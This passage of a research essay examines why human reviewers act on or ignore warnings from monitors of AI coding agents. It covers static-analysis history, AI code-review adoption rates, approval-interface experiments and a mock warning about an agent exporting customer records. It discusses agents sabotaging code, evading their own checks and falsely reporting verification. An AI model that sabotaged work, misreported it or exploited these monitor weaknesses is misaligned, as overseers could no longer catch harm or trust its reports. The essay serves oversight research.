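Reviewers use their own time to check a warning but bear little of the loss if they miss sabotage. In Manzey and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the students lost points both for missing a fault and for neglecting the arithmetic. That may be one reason they checked so willingly, and a reason to doubt that busy employees would.

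Of the 207 reports in which an agent had done harm or someone had demonstrated an attack, 42% involved files outside the project. Where the outcome was known, 40% involved permanent loss. Most users noticed the harm at once, but in 8% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell, the affected user never noticed. A reviewer who never noticed the harm from an action they approved would have no reason to check more carefully next time.

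The difference between who bears the delay and who bears the harm can't fully explain why people skip checks. Some of the people in these reports lost their own files, including personal documents with no backup, so even someone who would bear the full loss may decide that checking isn't worth the trouble. Those who lost files may have underestimated the risk or found the interruptions unbearable.

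A company can at least set aside paid hours for checks and move a deadline when a warning holds up the work, so that the reviewer doesn't have to absorb the delay. It can also make delay less disruptive. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, so the agent can keep working and the user can review everything at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agents noticed and reversed it. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision.

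A user in a hurry could accept the whole batch unread, but would make that decision only once, after the agent had finished. The approach doesn't work for irreversible harm. In the billing example, a file system can't recover customer records that have already left the company, so the tool would still have to interrupt the reviewer before the command ran.

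## What programmers do with automated warnings about code

Programmers ignored automated warnings about code long before AI agents started writing it. Most of those warnings came from static analysis tools, which examine source code without running it and flag likely faults, such as a line that will crash if a value is missing.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, an account by the company's engineers, gives six reasons why programmers ignore such tools, citing Johnson and colleagues (2013) among others. The tool may be slow or sit outside the programmer's usual work. Its warnings may be hard to understand or may not suggest a fix. Programmers may distrust it because of past false alarms. The fault may be possible in theory but never occur in practice, or fixing it may be too expensive or risky. Only the complaint about false alarms concerns accuracy, so programmers could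 still ignore a tool that was always right.

*A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (2025) cites a survey in which developers expected a false positive rate below 20%. In this field, that rate usually means the share of warnings that are wrong, so these developers wanted more than 80% of warnings to be correct.

### Google's limit on useless warnings

In 2006, Google began running a static analysis tool called FindBugs on its Java code every night and listing the results on an internal web page. Few engineers visited it. In May 2009, hundreds of them spent a week going through the warnings. They reviewed 3,954 and filed bug reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640, or 16% of those reviewed. Many of the faults were real but not important enough to fix.

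Google then showed the warnings as comments during code review. It dropped this system in 2011, partly because programmers had lost confidence in it after too many useless warnings.

Its successor, Tricorder, limits "effective false positives", which Google defines as warnings on which the programmer takes no positive action. These include correct warnings that programmers ignore because they misunderstand them, but not mistaken ones that lead someone to tidy up the code. For checks that appear during code review, fewer than 10% of warnings may be effective false positives. Each warning has "Please fix" and "Not useful" buttons. If the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks for a check exceeds 10%, the Tricorder team disables the check until its author improves it.

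By January 2018, reviewers were clicking "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, and people were clicking "Not useful" about 250 times. These numbers probably overstate the tool's usefulness, because someone who ignores a warning may click neither button. The 10% limit was somewhat arbitrary at first, although the engineers say it has suited developers.

The "Not useful" button also revealed correct warnings that programmers had rejected. One check flagged calls that gave a text-formatting function too many values. About once a week, someone complained that the check was wrong because the number of values matched the number of placeholders in their text. The check was right every time, because the function accepted only one kind of placeholder and these programmers had used others. The team rewrote the message to explain this, and the complaints stopped.

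These programmers read the warning, compared it with their code and dismissed it for a reason that made sense to them. Paying more attention or trusting the tool more might not have helped, because the warning left out a fact they needed.

### Facebook's nightly list and its review comments

Facebook's experience suggests that when and where a warning appears can matter more than its accuracy. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* describes the launch of Infer, a tool that checks code for faults such as crashes and memory errors. At first, Infer ran every night on the company's entire Android codebase. Its developers looked through the results and assigned 20 to 30 faults to the programmers they thought best able to fix them. The developers believed that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false, yet the programmers fixed almost none of the faults.

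The team then had Infer comment on each change during code review, usually within about 15 minutes. Programmers now fixed more than 70% of the faults it reported, although the analysis and its false positive rate were unchanged.

Facebook's programmers gave two explanations. First, a warning about old code interrupts their current work, and they have to recall how the old code works before they can judge the warning. During code review, they are already thinking about the code. Second, a warning from the nightly list may reach the wrong person, since whoever caused the fault may have moved to another project or left the company. A comment on a new change nearly always reaches someone responsible for it. Late warnings also compete with more tasks. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) notes that warnings about merged code usually join an engineer's task list, which can easily have hundreds of items.

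Timing may not explain the whole increase, because the nightly list included faults in code that people were already using, whereas the review comments covered only new faults. Google's engineers found in a survey that developers considered 74% of the faults flagged while they were building a program to be real problems, but only 21% of those found in code already in the shared codebase. By then, testing and review had probably caught the worst ones. Some of Facebook's improvement may therefore have come from warning about faults that mattered more. The nightly trial was also small. Even so, these differences are unlikely to explain all of a rise from almost nothing to 70%.

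The benefit may be smaller when an AI agent writes the code. A programmer who has just written a change still has it in mind during review, but someone reviewing an agent's change may never have understood it. A warning attached to a permission request may also interrupt the reviewer's other work. However, fixing a fault takes less effort if the agent can do it.

Facebook accepts more false alarms for security faults than for other faults, because missing one could expose users' data. It sends the security warnings to an on-call security engineer, who comments on the code change if necessary, so most programmers don't have to sort through the extra false alarms. Zoncolan, the tool that produces these warnings, found 43.3% of the company's severe security bugs, and more than 80% of its reports led to some action.

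### Whether reviewers can find the flaw

Static analysis warnings usually point to a specific line and often suggest a fix. A warning about sabotage might be much vaguer. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, tested how much a vague but correct warning helps.

The researchers had 146 people, most of them software developers, review about 140 lines of code containing a security flaw. For 80 of them, the flaw was a textbook one, SQL injection, which lets an outsider insert commands into a database query. For the other 66, the program failed to check whether a number was within a sensible range. After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what kind or where. Those who had missed it could then look again.

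| | Textbook flaw | Less familiar flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **Found in the first review** | 52 of 80 | 14 of 66 |
| **Found after the warning** | 13 of 28 | 7 of 52 |
| **Never found** | 15 of 80 | 45 of 66 |

Unlike most warnings from a monitor, this one was certain to be correct, came from the people who had written the code, and went to participants who had seen no false alarms. Yet only 20 of the 80 people who had missed a flaw found it on the second try. If reviewers won't refuse a change until they find the problem themselves, many correct warnings could have no effect even when reviewers trust the monitor completely.

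Eight participants who missed the less familiar flaw said they had mistaken an ordinary bug for the vulnerability. The researchers had added that bug to test whether people were making an effort. A reviewer who checks a vague warning about sabotage could make the same mistake, fixing a minor bug and approving the rest of the code.

The warning may have helped even less than the table suggests. No comparison group looked at the code again without a warning, and everyone answered questions about security between the two reviews. Some people might have done better on the second review because of the questions or the second look alone.

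The people who found the textbook flaw only after the warning evidently knew enough to recognize it. Most said they had been looking for other things and needed a reminder to think about security. Those who never found it mostly said they lacked the knowledge or experience. For the less familiar flaw, people blamed poor attention more often than lack of knowledge, despite the warning they had just received. These explanations aren't very reliable, because the researchers had already revealed the answer, and a flaw can seem obvious once someone has pointed it out.

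A later experiment separated attention from knowledge more clearly. In *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), 150 people reviewed 160 lines of code with two flaws. The program could write passwords to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with an outdated method. One group got no special instructions, and the other three were asked to look for security problems. Of those three, one also got a general checklist with 22 items, and another got a checklist with seven items chosen for this code. Both checklists covered both flaws.

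| Instructions | Found the logged passwords | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|
| **No mention of security** | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| **Look for security problems** | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| **The same, with a 22-item checklist** | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| **The same, with a 7-item checklist** | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

Asking people to look for security problems raised the share who found the logged passwords from 3% to 46%, and the share who found the outdated method from 21% to 61%. Neither checklist detectably improved on these rates, although the groups were small enough that a modest improvement could have gone undetected.

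People's comments suggest why the checklists didn't help more. Those who missed the outdated method, with or without a checklist, mostly said they didn't know enough. One had considered the method and decided "it was a good choice." A checklist question about whether the program protects passwords properly can't help someone who wrongly believes it does. People who missed the logged passwords more often said they had overlooked them or been concentrating on something else.

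A warning that only makes reviewers look more closely should help them catch sabotage they would recognize once they noticed the code. They need an explanation or a more knowledgeable colleague to catch other sabotage.

This experiment is not enough reason to add "look for security problems" to every review. Participants saw the instruction once, before a single review, and developers who saw it fifty times a day would probably stop noticing it. The results also include only the flaws people found, so they don't show whether the instruction led people to object to harmless code more often.

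### How often AI review comments lead to changes

Many software projects now use AI reviewers, which are language models that comment on proposed changes. They are probably the closest thing in wide use to a monitor for code review, although they look mainly for ordinary faults and possible improvements.

In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) tracked comments from four such tools in public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Programmers acted on between 0.9% and 19.2% of each tool's comments, compared with 60% of comments by human reviewers in the same projects. They acted more often on comments from the two tools that commented on particular lines than on comments from the two that commented on whole files. About 40% of the most popular tool's comments contained no specific suggestion to act on. The researchers chose the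 tools in January 2025, and the language models behind them are now well out of date.

By late 2025, programmers were still less likely to adopt suggestions from newer AI tools than from people. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 public projects, up to November 2025. Projects adopted 16.6% of the code edits suggested by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those suggested by people. The gap was similar for edits meant to fix defects (16.7% and 53.7%), so programmers weren't just ignoring the AI's advice on style.

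However, AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and people made only 25,673. At these rates, projects adopted about 14,600 edits from AI reviewers and 14,500 from people. To get the AI reviewers' edits, programmers had to deal with about 73,000 other suggestions that they rejected or ignored.

About 86% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended after its first comment, but programmers who didn't reply hadn't always ignored the comment. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of how developers respond to AI review comments, describes some who fixed the problem without marking the comment as resolved, and others who postponed the work or passed it to someone else.

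Developers often have good reasons for rejecting an AI reviewer's comments. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined feedback on CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, and found that developers had rejected 56.3% of its reviews. Some reviews were wrong, and others conflicted with what the developer wanted, suggested work outside the purpose of the change, or raised a problem the developer had already dealt with. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), the most common complaints were that AI comments were incomplete (54%), too long or complicated (53%), or too numerous (39%).

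Technology companies report better results from their own tools. According to *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026), programmers at Google resolved nearly 40% of the comments from AutoCommenter, which flags code that departs from the company's written coding advice. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI reports that its programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the comments from its AI reviewer.

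| Source of the comments | Share that led to a change |
|---|---|
| **AI tools commenting on whole files (Sun and colleagues)** | 0.9% and 4.2% |
| **AI tools commenting on particular lines (Sun and colleagues)** | 6.5% and 19.2% |
| **AI suggestions in 300 public projects (Zhong, Noei and colleagues)** | 16.6% |
| **Google's AutoCommenter** | About 40% |
| **OpenAI's reviewer (Trębacz and colleagues)** | 52.7% |
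| **Human suggestions in 300 public projects (Zhong, Noei and colleagues)** | 56.5% |
| **Human comments (Sun and colleagues)** | 60% |

Better technology probably explains part of OpenAI's higher figure. Its reviewer can search the whole codebase and run code, and Trębacz and colleagues found that these abilities helped a model catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms. But the studies also measured adoption differently. Zhong, Noei and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted only if the final code resembled the suggested edit, while OpenAI counted any change that addressed the comment. OpenAI was also measuring its own product among its own staff.

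None of these percentages measures how often programmers act on correct warnings, because each counts correct and wrong comments together. If 80% of OpenAI's comments were correct and programmers acted only on those, they would have acted on 66% of the correct ones. If 60% were correct, the figure would be 88%.

### Fewer false alarms at the price of missed faults

OpenAI deliberately made its reviewer less sensitive. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers will bypass a tool that is "slow, noisy, or cumbersome," so they accepted that it would miss somewhat more faults in return for fewer false alarms. They want it to make comments that maximize

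chance the comment is correct × cost saved − cost of checking − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

Unlike the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile, this formula includes the harm a false alarm does beyond the time spent checking it. Suppose a check costs $10, a false alarm costs another $10 in annoyance and lost trust, and fixing an ordinary fault saves $100. A comment is then worthwhile if it has more than an 18% chance of being correct. If the comment is about sabotage that would cost $1 million, a one in 50,000 chance of being correct is enough.

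This would justify showing reviewers an enormous number of false warnings about sabotage if each one cost only $10. But the cost rises as false alarms accumulate, because reviewers respond less to correct comments. A company whose monitor warns about remote chances of sabotage therefore has reason to keep those warnings separate from ordinary review comments, as Facebook did when it sent uncertain security warnings to specialists.

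When OpenAI trains models to write code, it uses automated checks that are more sensitive than the reviewer its programmers see. Trębacz and colleagues consider extra false alarms acceptable during training because the aim is to catch as many mistakes as possible and no programmer has to read the results.

### Where sabotage differs from an ordinary fault

Ordinary faults are common enough for a moderately accurate tool to be useful. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six AI reviewers on short, self-contained functions. If 30% of the functions were faulty, about 12% of the reviewers' rejections would be of correct code. If 10% were faulty, about 35% would be. If the same error rates applied to sabotage, and one change in 1,000 were sabotaged, about 98% of rejections would be false alarms. Asking the same model again wouldn't help much. When the reviewers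 reassessed 167 correct programs they had rejected, they accepted only 28.

Google's limit would be very hard for a sabotage monitor to meet. To keep wrong warnings down to 10% at the same base rate, the example monitor from earlier sections would need a threshold so strict that it caught only about 24% of sabotage. At its usual threshold, about 96% of its warnings are wrong, so under Google's rule the team would switch it off. The rule works well for choosing among checks for ordinary faults, but it would remove a monitor that could be worth having for the few disasters it prevents.

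Sabotage is also harder to confirm. A programmer can often settle a warning about a crash by running the code with the right input. In the billing example, code that sends customer records to an outside address could be theft or a feature that a client requested. The code may be identical in both cases, so the reviewer has to find out what the company asked for. Google's and Facebook's fix rates come mostly from problems that a programmer could settle by looking at the code.

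The experience with ordinary faults is encouraging in one respect. Some sabotage would be code that is faulty whatever the motive, such as code that lacks a security check, and a programmer can fix it without deciding whether anyone meant harm. Suppose that one change in 20 has a security flaw and one in 1,000 is sabotaged. With the example's error rates, 70% of a monitor's warnings would be correct if it warned of security flaws, but only 4.3% if it warned of sabotage. Programmers might act on warnings of security flaws much more often, and their fixes would remove the harmful code even if nobody recognized it as sabotage. However, a programmer who takes sabotage for an honest mistake has no reason to look for more of it or to stop the agent.

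Static analysis developers rarely had to worry about programmers trying to defeat their tools, as a malicious agent might. The risk could be greater when the same model writes and reviews the code, as at OpenAI, where Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to get around its own checks. They can't measure this directly, so they compare how often the reviewer's comments lead to changes. The rate was 46% for code written entirely by the company's agent and 53% for code written by people, which they take as a sign that the reviewer works about as well on both. But the comparison covers only problems the reviewer commented on, so the rates might not change even if the agent learned to write sabotage that the reviewer never flagged.

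Trębacz and colleagues also worry that teams will treat a review with no comments as a guarantee of safety. Some projects may already be leaving much of their code review to AI. In popular public projects, 84% of the pull requests that AI agents wrote had either no recorded review or reviews only by other agents, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026). Maintainers may have read some of these changes without leaving a comment, but if no one read a change, no one could act on a correct warning about it.

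## What a warning should show the reviewer

When reviewers do read a warning, their decision depends partly on what the warning shows. Judging a warning's design, like judging a monitor, requires measuring both the share of harmful actions that reviewers approve and the share of harmless ones that they refuse. A prompt in large red letters could reduce harmful approvals just by scaring reviewers into refusing nearly everything, including harmless actions.

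### Stating the consequence

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured both numbers for four ways of asking for approval. They studied requests that look harmless on their own. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, but nobody could tell from the request alone that the file contains the raw invoice rows the user wanted to keep private.

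The 80 participants were unpaid volunteers from social media communities. Each used one of the four interfaces to decide on 12 requests, six of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions about email, shared documents and purchasing. The first interface was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full chronological log of the agent's steps.

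The fourth interface contained the same facts as the third but organized them around the consequence of approving. It showed the user's restriction at the top and, just above the buttons, a statement of what the action would do given the earlier steps. For the invoices, the statement began, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." Participants could open the logged steps behind the statement, and they had to judge for themselves whether the action broke the user's rule.

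| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conventional prompt** | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| **With exact details** | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| **With instructions and full log** | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| **Organized around the consequence** | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organizing those facts lowered harmful approvals by a further 8.3 percentage points, or 7.9 after adjusting for differences among people and tasks. The 95% credible interval for the adjusted figure runs from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. Organizing the facts probably helps, but with 20 people per interface, the study can't rule out that it makes no difference.

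People also approved fewer harmless requests with the consequence display (85.8%) than with the conventional prompt (91.7%), so some of the fall in harmful approvals could be due to caution. As a rough estimate from the bell-curve model in earlier sections, if people with the conventional prompt had only become cautious enough to lower their approval of harmless requests to 85.8%, they would still have approved about 43% of the harmful ones. People with the consequence display approved 24%, so most of their advantage seems to come from being better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

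The display did no better than the log when the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to convey such a chain, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account.

Decisions with the consequence display took about twice as long as with the conventional prompt, which matters more when harm is rare. Suppose the rates in the table held for 10,000 requests, ten of them harmful. Using the consequence display for every request would stop about three more harmful requests than the conventional prompt, but it would also cause about 580 more needless refusals and take 47 more hours. If the company used it only for the 209 requests that the example monitor flags, it would still stop almost three more harmful requests, with about 12 more needless refusals and one more hour.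 A detailed display therefore makes much more sense for flagged requests than for all requests.

The rates probably wouldn't hold, though. Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, and reviewers who seldom see harm demand stronger evidence before they refuse. If only 4.3% of flagged requests were harmful, as with the example monitor, then under the bell-curve model, reviewers who tried to be right as often as possible would catch about 3% of the flagged sabotage with the conventional prompt and 19% with the consequence display. Better evidence would then make a larger relative difference, but it would not make up for the rarity of harm. The effect could weaken further as reviewers got used to seeing a statement in the same place.

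The statements in the experiment were also always true. In a separate test, the monitor meant to produce them recognized 107 of 120 harmful cases, missed seven, and marked the other six as having too little evidence to judge. A reviewer who trusts a confident but incomplete summary could do worse than one who reads the log. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing how people respond to summaries that are deliberately wrong.

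### Clearer displays and false confidence

A better display can make people more confident in their decisions without making the decisions much better. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found this in the last of the three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The AI agent they studied browsed the web to answer questions and carry out small tasks.

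In the first study, participants used the agent's existing display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. The display contained the information, but participants found it wordy and repetitive.

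The second study tested three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the requirements a correct answer had to meet, along with the agent's assumptions. People recognized 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the checklist. Each display came with different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect the difficulty of the questions.

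Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical." A sensible plan is weak evidence of a correct result, because the agent may have carried out one of the steps incorrectly. A display that emphasizes the plan draws attention to the part most likely to look fine.

In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record of the agent's steps and compared this with the original display. People who spotted a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the linked checklist, down from 271. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the gain came from rejecting two fewer correct ones.

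| Participant's decision | Confidence with original display (1–7) | Confidence with checklist (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted a correct answer** | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| **Accepted a wrong answer** | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| **Rejected a wrong answer** | 3.5 | 4.2 |

With the original display, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a correct one, but this difference disappeared with the checklist. That is a loss, because doubt might lead a reviewer to take a second look or ask a colleague. The evidence is thin, since people accepted only 11 wrong answers with each display, and the plausible range for the increase in confidence is from almost nothing to very large.

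The checklist's green check marks may have contributed. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a check mark. Hossain and colleagues took their facts from a separate record of the agent's actions. People's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the consequence display than with the log. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that the source of the facts was responsible, but a warning that repeats the agent's claims in a tidier format seems like a poor idea.

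### Evidence that is quick to check

A warning should help the reviewer check whether it is correct. A fluent explanation is weak evidence of that, just as it is weak evidence that an agent's report is correct. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning and approving work with coding agents, cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept AI recommendations whether or not these were correct, while sources could help people judge when to rely on them. Evidence is useful because it differs between correct warnings and false alarms. For example, if a warning says that code would send billing records to a stranger's server, the reviewer can look up the destination and see whether it belongs to the company.

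Evidence helps only if people look at it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people checked more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. Explanations reduced misplaced reliance when they made checking easier or the consequences clearer. Telling reviewers to be more careful, by contrast, "treats attention as a personality trait." Most reviewers hardly need the reminder. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 68% of developers were already very or extremely concerned about agents leaking secrets, and 62% about unsafe commands.

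Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found that people readily look at evidence when it is one click away. They asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict on the same screen. Nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that offered links to outside websites, people clicked 10% to 28% of them.

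Participants were less likely to open all the evidence when the system explained its verdict. Of those who saw only the verdict and a percentage for the system's certainty, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also got a written explanation, depending on the type. But the explanations didn't detectably change how often people followed the system's correct or incorrect verdicts. With easy access to evidence, participants followed 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones. One document and an explanation may have been enough to judge these short claims, but a reviewer judging sabotage has more to lose by skipping the evidence.

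Some participants treated a document as more credible because it contained statistics, although they didn't know the document's source. Precise figures could likewise make a warning more persuasive than it should be, so a reviewer needs a way to see where each figure came from.

What a command does when it runs may be the most useful evidence to show about it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shall We Approve?*, using a language model as the approver. They built 102 tasks in which a project's own tool would damage files, and paired each with a harmless version that had the same request and command and differed only in the tool's code.

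| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversation and command** | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| **The same, with predicted effects** | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| **The same, with effects seen in a test run** | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the code's effects reduced harm, but the approver still blocked most of the matching harmless versions because the prediction left it uncertain. A test run in an isolated copy of the project gave the approver different evidence for harmful and harmless code. Prediction would look like the better design if the two were judged only by harm.

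Wu, Chen and colleagues condensed the record of a typical test run from more than 60 kilobytes to about one. They didn't test whether people would use the shorter report as effectively as the model did. A test run also shows only what a command did once, and an attacker's code might behave differently the next time.

### Saying how likely the danger is

Most alarms are either on or off. A graded alarm, which researchers call a likelihood alarm, indicates how probable the danger is, for example with yellow for "possible" and red for "probable." Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested the idea in 1988 with people who tracked a target while watching a display of four numbers for problems. They concluded that graded alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to the load. Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information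 on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, found that people with a graded alarm may respond to fewer alarms overall, but more of their responses go to true ones. This benefit was clearest when people were busy.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared three alarms in a simulated chemical plant. The 44 students did arithmetic while an alarm checked 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. Every version flagged 68 containers, of which 43% were faulty, and the students could not check whether an alert was correct. The last two columns of the table are estimates, which assume that students chose at random among alerts of the same color because they had no other information.

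| Alarm | Alerts acted on | Faults repaired | Needless repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red only** | 38 of 68 | 16 | 22 |
| **Red and yellow** | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | 18 | 10 |
| **Red, amber and yellow** | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | 20 | 9 |

The students acted on every red alert once red meant "probably faulty." Wiczorek and colleagues found significantly fewer needless repairs with both graded alarms, but no significant reduction in missed faults, which matters more for sabotage.

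The students with three colors ignored almost all the yellow alerts, as if yellow meant nothing was wrong. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that the students may have reduced the system to two states, acting on red and amber and ignoring the rest. If so, a plain alarm with a stricter threshold would probably work about as well, and developers would gain little by adding more colors.

Grades could still help a code reviewer a great deal. Splitting the example monitor's 209 warnings at the strict threshold described earlier would put 16 warnings in the upper group, six of them correct, and 193 in the lower group, three of them correct. A reviewer who properly checked the whole upper group and ignored the lower one would stop six of the ten sabotaged changes. A reviewer who saw identical warnings and checked 4.3% of them, to match the share that are correct, would stop fewer than one on average.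 But grades would also give reviewers a reason to skip the three sabotaged changes in the lower group, so someone still has to decide how to handle those.

A monitor's scores are hard to convert into probabilities because nobody knows the base rate of sabotage well enough, so a warning labeled "90% likely" could be wrong most of the time. It is safer to show the monitor's record, such as how many of the last 40 warnings at the same level proved correct. The company would have to record the result of each check, and the figure would be unstable if only a few warnings had proved correct.

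### What the monitor should read

The quality of a warning also depends on what the monitor sees. When the monitor is a language model checking another model's work, developers may give it that model's account of how it did the job. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how such accounts affect the monitor.

Five models acted as overseers in 19 tasks, each asking for a restaurant that met several requirements. The recommendation either met them all or broke exactly one, and whenever it broke one, the overseer could see a customer review that exposed the error. The explanation attached to the recommendation ranged from none at all, to a four-step summary, to a detailed report that claimed careful checking. In the most elaborate version, the report for a wrong recommendation falsely stated that the broken requirement had been verified.

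Across 4,551 judgments, the overseers caught 99% to 100% of the errors, however convincing the account they were given. But detailed accounts made them reject more correct work. When the reviews weren't labeled with the name of the restaurant they described, the share of correct recommendations they rejected rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one. The increase varied greatly by model. One overseer's rate rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates of two Anthropic models changed little.

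In about 60% of these false alarms, the overseer's objection was that it was unclear which restaurant a review was about. Adding the restaurant's name to each review eliminated that objection and cut the odds of a false alarm by about two-thirds. Three of the five models still rejected more correct work as the accounts grew more detailed. They often treated a requirement as broken because no review confirmed it, and a longer account seems to give a suspicious overseer more claims to doubt.

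Chen and colleagues estimated the cost with a simple formula:

expected cost = misses × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm

For 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong, overseers given no account would make 202 mistakes: 7 misses and 195 false alarms. Overseers given a detailed account would make 300, all of them false alarms. If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, giving no account is better. The detailed account prevents 7 misses but adds 105 false alarms, so it is worth using only if a miss does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm.

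When errors are rare, the required ratio is much higher. If one change in 1,000 were sabotaged, a miss would have to be about 15,000 times as harmful as a false alarm. Sabotage could do that much harm, but a monitor that flagged 60% of harmless changes would produce about 6,000 false warnings for every 10,000 changes, and no team would check them all. The benefit is also doubtful, since the difference in misses comes from about four judgments out of 285.

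These results give a second reason to hide the agent's explanations from its monitor, as Anthropic did, since doing so may prevent false alarms in some models. However, the errors in the restaurant tasks were always plainly visible. When harm is harder to see, a detailed explanation might still mislead an overseer, or it might help the overseer find the harm.

### One warning, written badly and well

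Suppose the monitor flags the command that would send out customer records from the billing project. A poor warning might look like this:

> **Security notice**
>
> This command may be unsafe. The agent reports that it is sending sample data to an outside service to check the format, which is a normal step in this task. Please review carefully before continuing.
>
> Approve | Cancel

A better one might look like this:

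> **Approving this command would send 48,210 customer records outside the company.**
>
> Your instruction: "Fix the totals in the billing report. Don't share customer data."
>
> In a test run without a network connection, the command read the customer table and tried to send it to an address that this project has never used. (Open: records, address, log)
>
> Not known: whether anyone at the company has approved this address.
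>
> Warning level: high. Of the last 40 warnings at this level, 15 were correct.
>
> Refuse and suggest another way | Refuse | Approve

Nobody has tested the second version as a whole, but some evidence supports each change. The first line states the consequence instead of a general danger, as did the interface with the fewest harmful approvals in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. "May be unsafe" also leaves the reviewer to find the problem without help, which most participants in Braz and colleagues' first experiment couldn't do even after a correct warning.

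The warning should next show the reviewer's own instruction, because sending records to an outside service would be fine in some projects. When Hossain and colleagues stopped their monitor from comparing actions with the user's restrictions, it recognized 30 of 80 harmful cases that depended on earlier steps, down from 69. False alarms on harmless cases rose from 5 to 15 out of 120. A reviewer who can't see the instruction would probably have similar trouble.

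The test run gives the reviewer a record of what the command did instead of a guess. A record like this allowed the approver in Wu, Chen and colleagues' experiment to stop blocking harmless twins. The links put the evidence one click away, as Warren and colleagues did, so the reviewer can check the figure of 48,210 instead of trusting it. Ease of checking also seems to explain why interrupting alerts worked in only some of Li and colleagues' tasks.

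The second version leaves out the agent's explanation, which made the command sound like a reasonable step. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, steps that sounded reasonable reassured people who accepted wrong answers. A reviewer who wants the explanation can still read it in the log after seeing the evidence.

The line about what is not known keeps the warning from sounding more certain than it is and gives the reviewer something specific to find out. Some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study liked the checklist because it showed what the agent had failed to find. The warning level shows that this warning deserves more attention than most, while the record of 15 out of 40 shows that it may well be false. Seeing that record could lead some reviewers to approve too quickly. Without it, though, they would discover the false alarms for themselves and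 might then trust the next warning even less.

The new warning also omits "Please review carefully", which calls for effort without making the work easier. The new first button makes refusing less disruptive, because the reviewer can tell the agent to continue the task with made-up records. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study had asked for an alternative to accepting or rejecting the agent's suggestion. Some agents already let users attach comments or changes to an approval, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

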